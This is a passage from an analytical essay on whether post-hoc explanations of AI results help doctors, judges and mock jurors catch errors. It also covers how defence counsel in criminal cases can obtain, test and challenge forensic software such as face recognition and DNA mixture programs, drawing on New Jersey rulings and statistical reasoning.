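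Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped doctors to identify errors. However, the doctors who saw the reasoning also received better advice, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its accuracy to 80%, from 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. Among cases where all three kinds of output were equally right or equally wrong, the reasoning had no significant effect. Spitzer and colleagues reply that this comparison leaves out the cases where the AI's help mattered most. Doctors who saw the reasoning still did better in another analysis, which adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct.

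Wrong diagnoses are a better test of overreliance. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, doctors followed the diagnosis 30.4% of the time if they saw the reasoning and 30.6% if they saw little more than the diagnosis. Seeing the reasoning apparently didn't help them reject it. When the diagnosis was right but the reasoning was faulty, 94.0% still followed it. The doctors seem to have judged the diagnosis from the scan and their own training, and paid much less attention to whether the explanation was sound.

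Doctors did worst with the ranked list, following a wrong first choice 80.0% of the time when its explanation was also wrong. The wrong cases differed between output formats, which may account for some of the gap. Even so, lawyers should not assume that a list of alternatives encourages caution just because it looks like the most cautious format.

In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) recorded where 19 intensive-care doctors looked while treating a mannequin in a simulated ward. The doctors chose doses, saw an AI recommendation with four explanations beside it, and then confirmed or changed their choice. They looked at the AI's screen more when the recommendation was unsafe, with an average of 962 gaze fixations against 704 for safe recommendations. Almost all of the increase was on the recommendation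 itself. The doctors had noticed something odd, but they did not clearly turn to the explanations to find out what it was.

With only 19 doctors, the study could have missed a moderate increase in attention to the explanations. It also showed explanations to every doctor, so it could not measure how they would have done without them.

In the two intensive-care studies, doctors who rated the explanations as more useful did not follow the explained advice more closely or look at the explanations more. If a vendor tells a court that 90% of analysts find its explanations helpful, that is evidence that analysts like the explanations, but not that the explanations affect what analysts do.

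### What a court can offer

The successful experiments suggest that explanations help when people have time and reason to check the AI's result, something to check it against, and a way to learn from their mistakes. Courts meet some of these conditions better than others.

A trial can give one disputed result far more time than any of these experiments did. People judged 16 used cars in a median of 17 minutes, and the fact-checkers had at most five minutes for each claim. An expert witness may spend hours on a single face match. But someone first has to decide that the match needs that much attention, and an overworked public defender may have only the explanation to base that decision on. Jurors are in court for days, but they hear the explanation at the witness's pace and along with much else.

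Defence counsel has a strong incentive to find an error in an AI result, while the laboratory that produced the result has less. Jurors may take their duty seriously but have no personal stake in checking a technical exhibit. Incentives don't always make explanations useful, though. When Cohen and colleagues paid people for right answers to the shape puzzles, the explanations still did not help.

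The independent evidence available depends on the tool. With face recognition, jurors can compare the two photographs, but that is hardly a separate check when the software picked the defendant because he resembled the person in the image. Jurors cannot interpret a DNA mixture themselves. Often the best check is evidence from outside the software, such as a phone record that puts the defendant in another town. If the fact-checking result also applies to criminal cases, a lawyer who finds the explanation satisfying may be less likely to look for that record.

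In nearly all of these experiments, people had to check the AI's output without help. In court, an opposing lawyer can make checking easier for everyone else. For example, if counsel points out that the explanation relies on the jaw and that the jaw is in shadow, jurors need only look at the photograph. This helps only if counsel notices the shadow. Experiments with judges and mock jurors come closer to the courtroom situation.

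Above all, courts lack feedback on whether AI results were right. The verdict does not show whether a face match was correct, since a jury may convict because of a false match or acquit despite a true one. Even a judge, who sees many more cases than a juror, could admit the same kind of explanation in 50 trials without learning in which of those trials the match was false.

A defence expert with access to the software could test its explanations herself. She could run it on 100 pairs of photographs with known answers, and read each explanation before checking whether the match was right. If the explanations for false matches looked just like those for true ones, she could tell the jury so.

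## How judges and jurors respond to explanations

Researchers have tested explanations on far fewer judges and mock jurors than doctors or online volunteers. The best evidence on judges comes from a small study in which they first misread the explanations and then ignored them. Most research on jurors measures whether they find AI evidence convincing, but a defendant facing a false match needs them to notice that the match is wrong.

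### Eight judges and a risk score

Yacoby and colleagues used counterfactuals to explain a pretrial risk assessment called the Public Safety Assessment. It gives points for the defendant's age, charge and criminal history and turns them into two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of a new arrest if he is released and one for the risk that he misses a court date. A table chosen by local officials then converts the scores into recommended conditions, such as a monthly phone call or home detention.

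The tool makes a prediction and does not identify who committed a crime, so it is not forensic evidence. It is also simple enough to calculate by hand, so an explanation of it should be easier to follow than one of a neural network.

The researchers interviewed eight sitting judges from two states by video, for about an hour each. The judges had served 16.4 years on average, and all worked in districts that used the tool. They read about invented defendants, based on real cases from a county in Iowa, and thought aloud as they chose release conditions. They saw the counterfactuals only after choosing, and could then revise their decisions. For one defendant, the tool had recommended option A, the least restrictive. The counterfactuals showed that one more missed court date would have changed the recommendation to B, and that a pending charge would have changed it to C.

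All eight judges at first mistook the hypothetical changes in the counterfactuals for facts about the defendants. One judge, assessing a man who had missed court twice, read the counterfactual and concluded that "he's only got one failure to appear". Others wanted to know what the hypothetical pending charge was for. Some defendants had two sets of counterfactuals, one leading to stricter conditions and one to more lenient ones. This left one judge "at an impasse" because the two sets could not both be true of the same man.

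In a real hearing, a judge who mistook a hypothetical conviction for a real one might detain a defendant because of a crime he never committed. Yacoby and colleagues say this would probably violate the defendant's right to due process.

When the researchers explained that nothing about the defendant had changed, the judges stopped considering the counterfactuals. One asked, "If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?" Another said they would be "more firmly convinced I was right" because of the counterfactuals, although these contained no evidence about whether the decision was right.

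After four interviews, the researchers wondered whether their instructions were to blame, so they gave the other four judges a live presentation with examples of how to use a counterfactual. For instance, a judge could see how much a 22-year-old defendant's age had affected the recommendation, and adjust for it if age seemed unimportant. All four could summarise what the explanations meant, but they still misread the explanations when they reached the cases, and still ignored them once corrected. Teaching a judge what a counterfactual is may therefore not be enough for the judge to read the next one correctly.

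### Why the judges ignored the counterfactuals

Yacoby and colleagues think legal training caused much of the trouble. Law students learn to ask whether a person would still have been hurt if the defendant had taken more care, which means imagining that the defendant acted differently. The counterfactuals in the study instead showed how the tool behaved by changing his criminal record, which is fixed by the time he comes to court.

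This is plausible, but another of their examples suggests the opposite. In a discrimination case, a judge may have to ask whether a manager would have made the same decision if an employee had been of a different race. The employee's race is as fixed as a criminal record, and the question is about how the manager makes decisions. A counterfactual explanation has the same form but is about software instead of a manager, so judges do have some practice with this kind of reasoning.

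The difference may lie in what the judge has to decide. A discrimination case is about the manager's behaviour, whereas in the study the question was what to do with the defendant, and facts about the tool seemed irrelevant to that. A judge ruling on DNA software has to decide whether the software is reliable. If counsel shows that the likelihood ratio falls sharply when the analyst assumes one more contributor, that is clearly relevant to the ruling. Counterfactuals could therefore have more effect in an experiment that asked judges to rule on a tool's reliability.

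One of the eight judges did see a use for them. If a single change moved the recommendation from a monthly phone call to home detention, this judge would want to know why the tool was so sensitive. The researchers had hoped for this reaction, but the judge's first thought was that the original recommendation might be "not restrictive enough". When defence counsel shows that a result is fragile, a judge may therefore resolve the doubt against the defendant.

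The same judge suggested using counterfactuals to decide what to ask at a hearing. If a counterfactual showed that a recommendation depended on court dates the defendant had missed more than two years earlier, the judge could ask the lawyers what had happened since, which would be information the tool did not have. The judge might give the old absences less weight if the defendant had been through treatment and changed his life.

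Other research gives some support to this idea. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of how judges use algorithms, describes a 2025 study of 62 judges, some of whom outperformed the algorithm. The researchers added facts from the case reports, such as homelessness and aggravating circumstances, to a model that predicted the judges' decisions. The predictions improved for the judges who outperformed the algorithm and got worse for those who did not. This suggests that the better judges used relevant facts that the algorithm lacked, though 62 is a small sample for comparing types of judge.

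### How much eight judges can show

The judges in Yacoby and colleagues' study reacted so consistently that it is tempting to generalise, but eight people can agree by luck. Suppose that only 69% of all judges would react this way. A random group of eight would still be unanimous about one time in 20:

0.69⁸ ≈ 0.05

The eight judges were not a random sample either, since the researchers approached some directly and found others through recommendations. The researchers also tested only one way of displaying the counterfactuals, on judges who were used to working without them. A judge who could ask the tool about a particular change might find the answer more useful than a ready-made list.

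The judges' accounts of their own reasoning deserve more caution than their decisions. One said, "I never look at these", but others who claimed to focus on the details of the case also described following the recommendation. One judge believed that judges had been told to follow it, but the trainers had said only that nobody could evaluate the tool if judges never did. According to *Man and machine*, judges in another study followed the tool's recommendations 70% of the time. That figure does not measure the tool's influence, because the judges might have made many of the same decisions without it.

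### A bullet match in front of 569 mock jurors

Rogers and Vanderplas gave mock jurors a different kind of explanation, a general account of how the bullet-comparison algorithm works. They recruited American adults online and analysed the answers of 569 who passed two attention checks. Everyone read testimony about Richard Cole, who was charged with an attempted robbery at a convenience store. The only evidence against him was a comparison between a bullet from the scene and a gun found in his car.

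The testimony varied in three ways:

- The firearms examiner concluded that the bullet came from Cole's gun, that it did not, or that the comparison was inconclusive.
- The examiner either relied on a visual comparison alone or also reported the algorithm's match score. In the second case, another witness who had helped develop the algorithm explained its steps and limitations.
- The transcript either had no pictures or included images such as the inside of a barrel and a fired bullet. Jurors who also heard about the algorithm saw its grid of scores and plots of the scratches.

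The study has a 3 × 2 × 2 design, with 12 groups of 32 to 55 people each. Comparing the groups should show whether the algorithm or the pictures changed jurors' opinions.

Almost all participants thought highly of the evidence, whichever version they read. On a seven-point scale, 89% chose one of the top two ratings for the reliability of the examiner's comparison. Of the 259 who heard from the algorithm's developer, 250 rated that witness moderately or extremely credible. The ratings were so close to the top of the scale that the researchers could not tell whether the algorithm or the pictures had any effect. The study therefore does not prove that algorithm testimony has no effect on juries.

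The examiner's conclusion did have a clear effect:

| Examiner's conclusion | Voted to convict |
|---|---|
| Different gun | 10 of 196 (5%) |
| Inconclusive | 13 of 191 (7%) |
| Same gun | 112 of 182 (62%) |

Jurors who voted not to convict despite a match also distinguished between whether the gun was used in the crime and whether Cole committed it. On average, they put the chance that the gun was used at 76% and the chance that Cole committed the crime at 60%. That is sensible, since someone else could have fired the gun found in his car.

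The researchers had worried that jurors would read a match score of 0.34 as a 34% chance that the gun was involved. They found no sign of this. Jurors who heard the scores gave probabilities similar to those from jurors who did not.

The study could easily have missed a moderate effect on verdicts. Among jurors told that the bullets matched, 75 heard about the algorithm and 107 did not. With groups of that size, chance alone could produce a gap of about 14 percentage points in conviction rates.

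Jurors felt less sure that they understood the algorithm than that they understood the examiner's comparison. Among those who heard about both methods, 81% chose one of the top two ratings on a five-point scale for their understanding of the comparison, and 61% did so for the algorithm. Rogers and Vanderplas suggest that mathematical terms may have put people off. Jurors were rating their own understanding, and earlier research found such ratings to be a poor guide to what people know.

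The study's main limitation for understanding oversight of AI evidence is that the algorithm always agreed with the examiner. Jurors had no false match to catch, so the experiment could not measure overreliance on the algorithm. To measure it, researchers could give some jurors a high score that came from mislabelled scans, with or without an explanation, and count how many still voted to convict.

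The setting also differed from a trial because participants read a transcript alone, typically in about 18 minutes, and never discussed it with other jurors. Rogers and Vanderplas suspected that some did not fully understand which side a witness was testifying for, and they plan to use pictures of the speakers in later experiments. They also recommend tougher cross-examination about error rates and wrongful convictions, which might lower the ratings enough to reveal differences.

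In her 2024 dissertation, *Measuring Jury Perception of Explainable Machine Learning and Demonstrative Evidence*, Rogers worked on better ways to measure what jurors think. She compared rating scales with other kinds of answer, including verdicts, estimates of the chance of guilt, and how much people would bet they were right. She also developed a method for highlighting the parts of the testimony that people most often copied into their notes. This could help show whether an explanation gets jurors' attention, but jurors who note every step of an algorithm may still not know when to doubt it.

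Telling people that AI was used can also lower their confidence. In *Hypothetical Courtroom* (2026), a student study presented at the University of Lynchburg, mock jurors had less confidence in an expert witness once they learned that the expert had used AI. The study is weak evidence, and its case involved a psychopathic defendant rather than a forensic match. Even if the effect is real, general distrust of AI would not help jurors tell a good result from a bad one, and it could hurt a defendant whom DNA software had cleared.

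Other juror research has focused on other uses of AI. In *Publics' Perceptions of Machine Learning Based Risk Assessments*, Fine (2021) used mock trials to study predictions of future crime. In *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials*, Watamura, Liu and Ioku ran two experiments in Japan, each with about 1,700 people, on whether jurors defer to a judge or an AI on sentencing. Jurors who defer to an AI on punishment might treat a face match differently, because a sentence is partly a moral judgement.

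### What jurors do with a likelihood ratio

Jurors receive many forensic results as numbers, and an expert may try to explain what a number means instead of how the software produced it. This seems more useful, since it addresses how much the result adds to the other evidence. But jurors often do not use such numbers in a mathematically correct way.

In a 2018 experiment by Garrett, Mitchell and Scurich, which Rogers and Vanderplas summarise, mock jurors read about a fingerprint comparison by a program called FRStat. Some were told that the similarity between the prints was 10 times more probable if they came from the same person, and others were given figures of up to 100,000 times. The figure did not significantly affect how likely they thought it was that the defendant had left the prints.

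The size of a likelihood ratio should greatly affect what jurors conclude. Suppose the other evidence puts the odds that the defendant left the print at 1 to 100. A likelihood ratio of 10 raises those odds to 1 to 10, a probability of about 9%. A ratio of 100,000 raises them to 1,000 to 1, or about 99.9%.

Jurors may have had a sensible reason to discount the larger figure, because laboratories make mistakes. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that some error would make two different people's prints look this similar. A rough correction is:

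adjusted ratio = 1 / (1/LR + 1/100)

This turns a ratio of 100,000 into about 100, and a ratio of 10 into about 9. With the same starting odds, the juror should end up at about 50% in the first case and 8% in the second. Doubt about the laboratory can explain part of the jurors' reaction, but a juror with this much doubt should still respond very differently to the two ratios.

Thompson, Grady and Morrison (2025), in *Does explaining the meaning of likelihood ratios improve lay understanding?*, tested whether an explanation would help. Participants watched videos of expert testimony, a closer match to a trial than a transcript, and for some of them the expert explained what a likelihood ratio means. The researchers compared each person's odds before and after the testimony:

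effective likelihood ratio = odds after / odds before

For example, a juror who starts with odds of 1 to 100 and hears a likelihood ratio of 1,000 should finish with odds of 10 to 1. If she finishes at 2 to 1, she has treated the ratio as 200, a fifth of its stated value. If she commits the prosecutor's fallacy, she mistakes the ratio for the odds and finishes at 1,000 to 1, which is a hundred times too high.

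People who had heard the explanation were slightly more likely to match the expert's ratio exactly, but they were no less likely to give answers that fitted the prosecutor's fallacy. Thompson and colleagues concluded that they had no convincing evidence that the explanation improved understanding. They also considered whether something other than misunderstanding could have produced the results. An exact match is a strict test, since a juror who understood the ratio perfectly but distrusted the laboratory would fail it.

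The finding is a problem for anyone who wants to replace explanations of the software with test results, including Morrison, who co-wrote *The opacity myth*. Test results are also numbers, and a jury that treats 10 and 100,000 alike will learn little from them without help.

Changing the wording may help more than explaining the concept. Rogers and Vanderplas describe a 2001 study by Koehler in which people heard how rare a matching DNA profile was and had to work out how many people in a population of 500,000 would match. They answered correctly 60.7% of the time when the figure was a frequency, such as 1 in 1,000, and 42.1% of the time when it was a probability, such as 0.1%. People who heard a probability were also more likely to believe the suspect had left the DNA, even though the two figures meant the same thing.

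A prosecutor therefore has a reason to prefer the percentage. Defence counsel can ask the expert to convert it and tell the jury that about 500 people in a city of 500,000 would match. As in *R v Adams*, jurors would then have a number of people to consider, and might more easily see why the match alone does not identify the defendant.

### When the AI distracts from the investigation

PROBabLE Futures, a British research project led by Northumbria University, is using mock trials to study how AI evidence works in front of a jury. Its 2025 *Consultation Response to Sir Brian Levesons Independent Review of the Criminal Courts* urged the government to address the reliability and transparency of AI evidence before such evidence became common, and suggested mock trials as a way to find out what was needed. The project then wrote two trial scenarios and invited experts in policing, law, psychology,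 linguistics and the AI industry to criticise them.

The most common point was that the AI was rarely the real problem, although the organisers had expected hard questions about algorithms. A case could be weak because of how police gathered the evidence, who supervised them or what they disclosed. The experts warned that lawyers and jurors naturally concentrate on whatever is new, so arguing over the AI could distract them from a thin investigation.

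This warning came from a discussion of invented cases, so it does not show how often AI is at fault in real ones. It is still a good warning, and post-hoc explanations could add to the problem. If two experts spend a morning disputing a saliency map, the jury may hear too little about why nobody checked the defendant's alibi. Defence counsel should first decide whether the software is the weakest part of the prosecution's case.

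Several of the experts also thought jurors' belief in an AI tool would depend on whether someone could explain it to a layperson. They may be right about what persuades juries, but a false match can come with a clear explanation.

They were more comfortable with AI transcription of a recording than with object recognition based on a witness's description. Anyone can check a transcript against the recording. Their preference fits the experiments in which explanations helped most when people could easily check the answer. A witness's memory can't be checked this way, so even a careful explanation of the software would leave the memory, the least reliable part of the evidence, untested.

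Workshop participants also discussed who should explain the systems. Operators often press a button and receive a result, and may be unable to say how the system produced it. Participants generally favoured having an expert explain how the system works, while the police force keeps its own records of how it tested and used the tool. A force that uses face recognition should have those records ready before anyone asks for them at trial.

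In November 2026, Northumbria University announced mock trials covering Scotland and England and Wales, in *Pathbreaking mock trials to test how AI evidence affects justice*. By 23 November, the PROBabLE Futures project had reported the first trial in Paul's *PROBabLE Futures Holds Its First Mock Trial Exploring AI-Generated Evidence*, but had put no results on its project page.

Two mock trials can show what happens when a lawyer cross-examines the person giving an explanation, but they cannot measure the explanation's effect on verdicts, because each jury gives one verdict and nobody knows what it would have decided without the explanation. If the researchers can also listen to the jurors deliberate, they could learn whether anyone asks how often the software is wrong or the jury spends its time on how it works.

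## Getting access to the tool and testing it directly

Jurors can consider how often a tool is wrong only if somebody has found out and told them. In practice, defence counsel usually has to do this. Counsel has to learn that police or a laboratory used AI, obtain the records, find an expert, have the expert test the tool, and present the findings. A post-hoc explanation helps most with deciding what to test, and counsel has to overcome several other obstacles before that.

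### Learning that AI was used

Several of Jin and Salehi's interviewees believed that police deliberately hid their use of face recognition. One described "parallel constructions", in which police give a different account of how they came to suspect the client. Another said that police would mention only that an eyewitness had identified the client. Some software companies also forbid police to disclose a new product.

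Results from DNA software are often in the case file, but the lawyer may not recognise them as such. A report on ordinary DNA testing might give a 1 in 5 billion chance that a random person has the same profile. A report based on mixture software might say that the results are 5 billion times more probable if the defendant contributed to the sample than if they did not. Neither report has to mention software, and a lawyer who doesn't know the difference will see two equally damning matches. One defender found out that the local laboratory was adopting such a program only because a DNA expert had heard about it. By the time the defender asked, the laboratory was already using it.

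Requiring an explanation with every AI result would reveal which software was used, but so would requiring the report to name it.

### Obtaining the records

The New Jersey Appellate Division's decision in *State of New Jersey v. Francisco Arteaga* (2023) contains a good list of what counsel should ask for. In November 2019 a man robbed a shop in West New York, New Jersey. Detectives sent a still from the security footage to a state intelligence centre, where an investigator found no match and offered to try again with a better image. The detectives instead sent the footage to the New York police. A detective there took a still from it, searched the department's databases and named Arteaga as a "possible match". Two witnesses then picked his photograph out of separate sets.

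Arteaga's lawyer asked the prosecution for 13 items, which fall into four groups:

- **The software:** its name and version, its source code, the facial measurements it uses and their weights, its error rates, and its results in NIST's tests.
- **The search:** the original probe photo, every edited copy, the matching photo and its score, the meaning of the score, and the list of candidates.
- **The database:** its size, where the photographs came from, and who maintains it.
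- **The analyst:** the analyst's report and notes, name and training.

Only one of the 13 items, the list of measurements and weights, resembles a post-hoc explanation. The defence could not have learned from a saliency map of the match who else the software had listed as a possible match, whether the analyst had edited the photograph, or how often the software made mistakes with blurred footage.

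The prosecution handed over the matching photo with its score and the first ten candidates. The trial judge refused to order the rest, partly because the New York police were outside the prosecution's control. She also reasoned that the software had only supplied a photograph for the witnesses to look at. The Appellate Division, the state's mid-level appeals court, reversed her and ordered the prosecution to produce everything on the list.

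Other defence lawyers copied the list, and the New Jersey Supreme Court has now limited its use in *State v. Tybear Miles* (2026), a case about a fatal shooting in Jersey City. An informant watched footage recorded two blocks from the shooting, recognised a man he knew by a nickname and gave police the man's Instagram account. Police ran a face search on the profile picture, and the results included Miles. No witness identified Miles as the gunman.

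The court decided that the 13 items are not a checklist for every case. It ordered the prosecution to identify the software, its version, its database and its operator, and to hand over performance figures, the probe photo, any edited copies and the matches. The court said this basic information is the minimum for a fair trial in most cases. Even the state's Attorney General accepted that prosecutors should disclose how police had used the software. The court did not order disclosure of the source code, but Miles can ask for it again if he shows he needs it. The court did not discuss the measurements and their weights separately.

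This order of priority is sensible. Before the appeal, Miles had received four pages of search results. One search ranked him eighth of ten, below other people, and in the other the top five results were all pictures of him. The defence can use the list from the first search to suggest other suspects without knowing anything about how the software compares faces.

However, a court can't order anyone to produce records that don't exist. The New Jersey State Police told the prosecution that they had no record of a request in Miles's case, so it is unclear who ran the searches. One of Jin and Salehi's interviewees described officers who were required to keep only a screenshot of the first eight of about 200 results. An expert might still produce a saliency map from the two photographs, but it would not recover the names that weren't saved. Another interviewee had asked a software company for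 its bug reports and learned that it had none.

### Trade secrets and protective orders

Companies often refuse to release their software because its workings are a trade secret. *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey Appellate Division decision, sets out both sides of this dispute. Police arrested Pickett after a shooting in Jersey City. A laboratory could not interpret some of the DNA from a revolver and a ski mask by ordinary methods, but TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA mixtures, linked him to both items.

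Mark Perlin, a co-founder of the company behind TrueAllele, argued that the code should stay secret because at least ten other groups had developed similar software, a competitor would pay for the code, and companies that sell software don't usually publish their code. He also argued that the defence didn't need it, since the company had published its method and let people test the program online, and there were more than 30 validation studies. The program had about 170,000 lines of code, and he estimated that someone reading ten lines an hour would need about eight and a half years to read it all.

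The company offered to let Pickett's expert read the code under supervision and take notes by hand, but not run it. Any breach of confidentiality would carry an automatic liability of $1,000,000. Given Perlin's own estimate of how long the code would take to read, this was close to no access. One of Jin and Salehi's interviewees described another company's agreement that, read strictly, would have required an expert to get the company's permission before telling the court about an error.

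The Appellate Division chose a protective order, in which a judge decides who may see the material and how they may use it. Courts already use such orders when rival companies sue each other over software. A model order from the federal court in Northern California, which hears many large patent cases, lets experts print parts of the code and sets no fixed financial penalty. Pickett's lawyers proposed to exclude any expert with a commercial interest in a competing product. An order with that exclusion answers most of the commercial objection, because the expert would have no competing product to improve and could be punished for leaking the code.

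Most other courts had refused defendants' requests for an independent review of TrueAllele's code. The Appellate Division counted 18 such refusals, and criticised later courts for relying on a 2012 Pennsylvania ruling, which cited two validation studies without mentioning that Perlin had helped to write both.

*Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software* (Abebe, Hardt and colleagues, 2022) points out that reading source code can expose programming mistakes but reveals little about how often a program is wrong. The history of two other DNA programs suggests that the defence needs both the code and a working copy. New York City's Forensic Statistical Tool left some parts of the DNA out of its calculation without alerting the user, and experts discovered this only after a judge ordered the city to release the code. The court accepted that testing had first revealed the errors in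 STRmix, a rival of TrueAllele.

Prosecutors and developers dispute parts of this history. On 16 February 2021, STRmix (2021) objected that some of the briefs had misdescribed its software, in *Incorrect comments relating to STRmix in State of New Jersey v Corey Pickett*. The same day, prosecutors asked the court to reconsider, arguing that its ruling rested on incorrect information, according to *Hudson County files motion for reconsideration in New Jersey TrueAllele source code* (2021), a notice from TrueAllele's maker, Cybergenetics.

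To protect its code, a company might offer an explanation of the result instead of access to the program. The defence should not accept this, since an expert who can't run the program can't check the explanation either.

### Finding an expert

In New Jersey, a defendant who wants proprietary information such as source code has to show a "particularized need" for it. The judge considers whether there is a rational basis for the request, including any support from experts, and how specific it is. She also considers whether a protective order would safeguard the company's secrets, and anything else unusual about the case. In four New Jersey appeals, the defendants who had an expert's support got the code:

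| Case | Tool | Expert support for the request | Ruling on the code or algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ghigliotty* (2020) | 3D bullet imaging | Nothing concrete in the record | Order to produce them set aside as premature |
| *Pickett* (2021) | DNA mixtures | 24-page declaration | Produce under a protective order |
| *Arteaga* (2023) | Face recognition | Detailed declaration | Produce |
| *Miles* (2026) | Face recognition | No comparable declaration | Not yet |

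Four cases are too few to prove that the experts made the difference, but in the two without an expert, the appeal judges complained of a thin record. A defence lawyer needs an expert to get the software, but the expert may need the software before she can say what is wrong with it. Miles's lawyer told the Supreme Court that he didn't know how helpful the source code would be.

Experts who will work for the defence are hard to find. Jin and Salehi's interviewees said that many qualified people work for software companies or government laboratories, which have an interest in defending the tools. The few independent experts have too much work. In one jurisdiction the court pays experts only at the end of a case, and some won't take the job on those terms. Even requesting money for an expert can harm the defence if the prosecutor is in the room, because the lawyer has to explain what she hopes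 to find.

Some public defence offices employ their own technologists, and one interviewee described the difference as "night and day". Most offices can't afford this. Abebe and colleagues suggest that academics build standard testing software and write general affidavits about each tool's known weaknesses, which any lawyer could file. An affidavit would be especially useful when a lawyer first has to persuade a judge that she needs access to the tool.

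A post-hoc explanation might also help defence counsel persuade the judge. If a saliency map highlighted a shadow, she could cite it as a specific reason for wanting the edited copies of the photograph. But some lawyers already choose not to hire an expert because DNA evidence looks unbeatable, and then advise the client to plead guilty. A clear explanation of the match could easily make that mistake more common.

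### Testing under the conditions of the case

A tool with excellent average accuracy can be useless in a particular case. Abebe and colleagues imagine a DNA program that is right about 99% of mixtures and always wrong about the other 1%. If the defendant's sample belongs to that 1%, his result is wrong, and the jury can't learn this from the average. They propose "robust adversarial testing", in which the defence chooses the test conditions.

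1. Collect test cases with known answers. In practice these come from existing validation studies. One public database has several hundred DNA mixtures from two, three or four people.
2. Pick out the cases that resemble the defendant's. If his sample contained 100 picograms (trillionths of a gram) of DNA, the expert might take all the mixtures with 95 to 105. She could take those with the same number of contributors as a second group, and those that match on both as a third.
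3. Choose a measure of error and a limit. For DNA, the measure could be how often the program wrongly includes somebody who contributed nothing.
4. Run the program on every group and compare its errors with the limit.

In Abebe and colleagues' notation, the tool A passes if:

check(A, Q) = Pass for every Q in F

Here Q is a type of test case, F is the set of types the defence has chosen, and "check" compares the tool's performance with the limit. The tool has to pass for every type, so good results on large, clean samples can't make up for bad results on small ones.

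A judge may exclude defence tests on irrelevant conditions, and the prosecution would have good reason to object to a test set made up only of cases the tool is known to get wrong. Abebe and colleagues leave such disputes to the court.

The Appellate Division raised a more basic problem with testing DNA software. An expert can compare a breathalyser's reading with a blood sample, but a likelihood ratio has no true value to compare it with. The court concluded that examining the code was the closest substitute. This underrates testing, because an expert can mix DNA from known people and see what ratios the program gives to people who contributed nothing. If the ratios are sound, their average among non-contributors is no more than 1, so at most about 1 non-contributor in 1,000 should get a ratio of 1,000 or higher. If 20 in 1,000 did, the program would be overstating the evidence, even if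 its code was well written.

Prosecutors make a similar argument in defence of their tools. In a brief in another New Jersey case, *State v. Caneiro*, the State argued that the amount of testing against known answers counts in STRmix's favour, and complained that most of the defence's experts had never tried the program. This criticism is fair for any expert who could have tried it. But the existing tests still need to resemble the case, and some of the defenders whom Jin and Salehi interviewed doubted that they did. One had seen no study of a widely used gunshot detector in a big city with tall buildings and loud traffic.

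The defence could also rerun the analysis in the actual case if it had its own copy of the software. Interviewees said that laboratories typically ran DNA programs only on the prosecution's hypotheses. The prosecution might compare the defendant with an unrelated person, while the defence might want to compare him with his brother, who shares much of his DNA. A lawyer can ask the laboratory for another run, but some laboratories tell the prosecutor about the request and ask permission first, which reveals the defence's strategy.

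Explanations are most useful to the defence at this stage. More than 20 factors affect the performance of DNA mixture software, and nobody can test every combination. If a counterfactual explanation suggests that the result depends on the assumed number of contributors, the expert should test that first. A misleading explanation would waste some of her time, but the test result would still be sound.

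### How many trials are enough

Suppose an expert tests a program 30 times under the conditions of the case and finds no errors. This sounds reassuring, but a program with a substantial error rate could do the same by luck. If the true error rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of no errors in n trials is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

With an error rate of 10%, the chance of 30 trials without an error is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. To find the highest error rate that the test has not ruled out at 95% confidence, set the formula equal to 0.05 and solve for p:

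| Trials, all without error | Highest error rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If a tool makes no errors in testing, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a rough upper limit on its error rate. After 30 trials without an error, the rate could still be as high as about 10%, and after 300, about 1%.

Validation figures matter for adversarial testing because each condition added to match the defendant's sample leaves fewer test cases. In a hypothetical example, a laboratory has tested its program on 300 DNA mixtures without an error, and tells the court that the error rate is probably below 1%. Only 100 of the mixtures had four contributors, like the defendant's, and only 30 of those contained as little DNA as his. With no errors in 30 tests, the laboratory can say only that the error rate for samples like his is probably below about 10%.

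Under Abebe and colleagues' method, a tool fails the check if there are too few relevant cases to measure its performance with confidence. This rule is hard on the prosecution, but the prosecution is the side relying on the tool. The defence could abuse the rule by adding conditions until so few test cases remain that any tool would fail. Abebe and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off, and a judge would have to decide which conditions matter.

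Face recognition needs far more trials because searches cover so many people. The invented robbery case assumed a false match rate of 1 in 100,000. To support that figure, an expert would need about 300,000 comparisons between different people with no false matches. She could get them from fewer than 800 photographs by comparing every face with every other, but the comparisons would not be independent, since one man with a very ordinary face would appear in hundreds of them. She should therefore treat the formula as optimistic and use more people.

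Chance can also make a good tool look bad. Suppose a program's true error rate is 1% in all conditions, and the defence tests 20 conditions with 30 trials each. The chance of at least one error in any given condition is:

1 − 0.99³⁰ = 26%

About five of the 20 conditions would therefore show an error, and one error in 30 looks like a rate of more than 3%. If the defence presented only those five, the prosecution could rightly call the result misleading. The expert can avoid this by choosing the conditions before she runs the program and reporting all 20 results.

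### Presenting the findings

Counsel then has to persuade people who may already trust the software. Some of Jin and Salehi's interviewees said that judges admitted DNA mixture results because they confused them with ordinary DNA tests, which are much better established. Others thought judges deferred to the police. One interviewee said that jurors who hear a likelihood ratio of 800 octillion treat it as certain.

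The two sides may also disagree about what counts as an error. If a face search returns ten people and the right person is among them, the prosecution can call the search a success, while the defence can call it nine false matches. Counsel should state her definition and, as with DNA matches, present errors to the jury as counts, such as wrong matches in 3 of 30 photographs as dark as the one in the case.

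An explanation can be useful alongside a result like that. Jurors might dismiss three errors as bad luck but take them more seriously if the expert has confirmed that each wrong match depended on the same kind of shadow.

If police used the software's result only as a lead, the lawyer may never get a hearing on its reliability, because admissibility hearings cover only evidence the prosecution plans to present. The New Jersey Supreme Court said the lawyer can still use the records to challenge the identifications that followed the search, question the detectives about how they used the software, or point to the other people on the list.

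Sometimes a challenge ends before the court hears any findings. Several of Jin and Salehi's interviewees had come close to a serious challenge, for example by winning access to the software, but then the prosecution or the company withdrew the evidence. In other cases the prosecution offered a better plea deal. A lawyer has to do what is best for her client, so she will usually welcome either outcome. But the software remains untested, and the next defendant's lawyer has to start over. Jin and Salehi therefore call for independent testing before anyone uses such software in a criminal case.

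## Using an interpretable model instead

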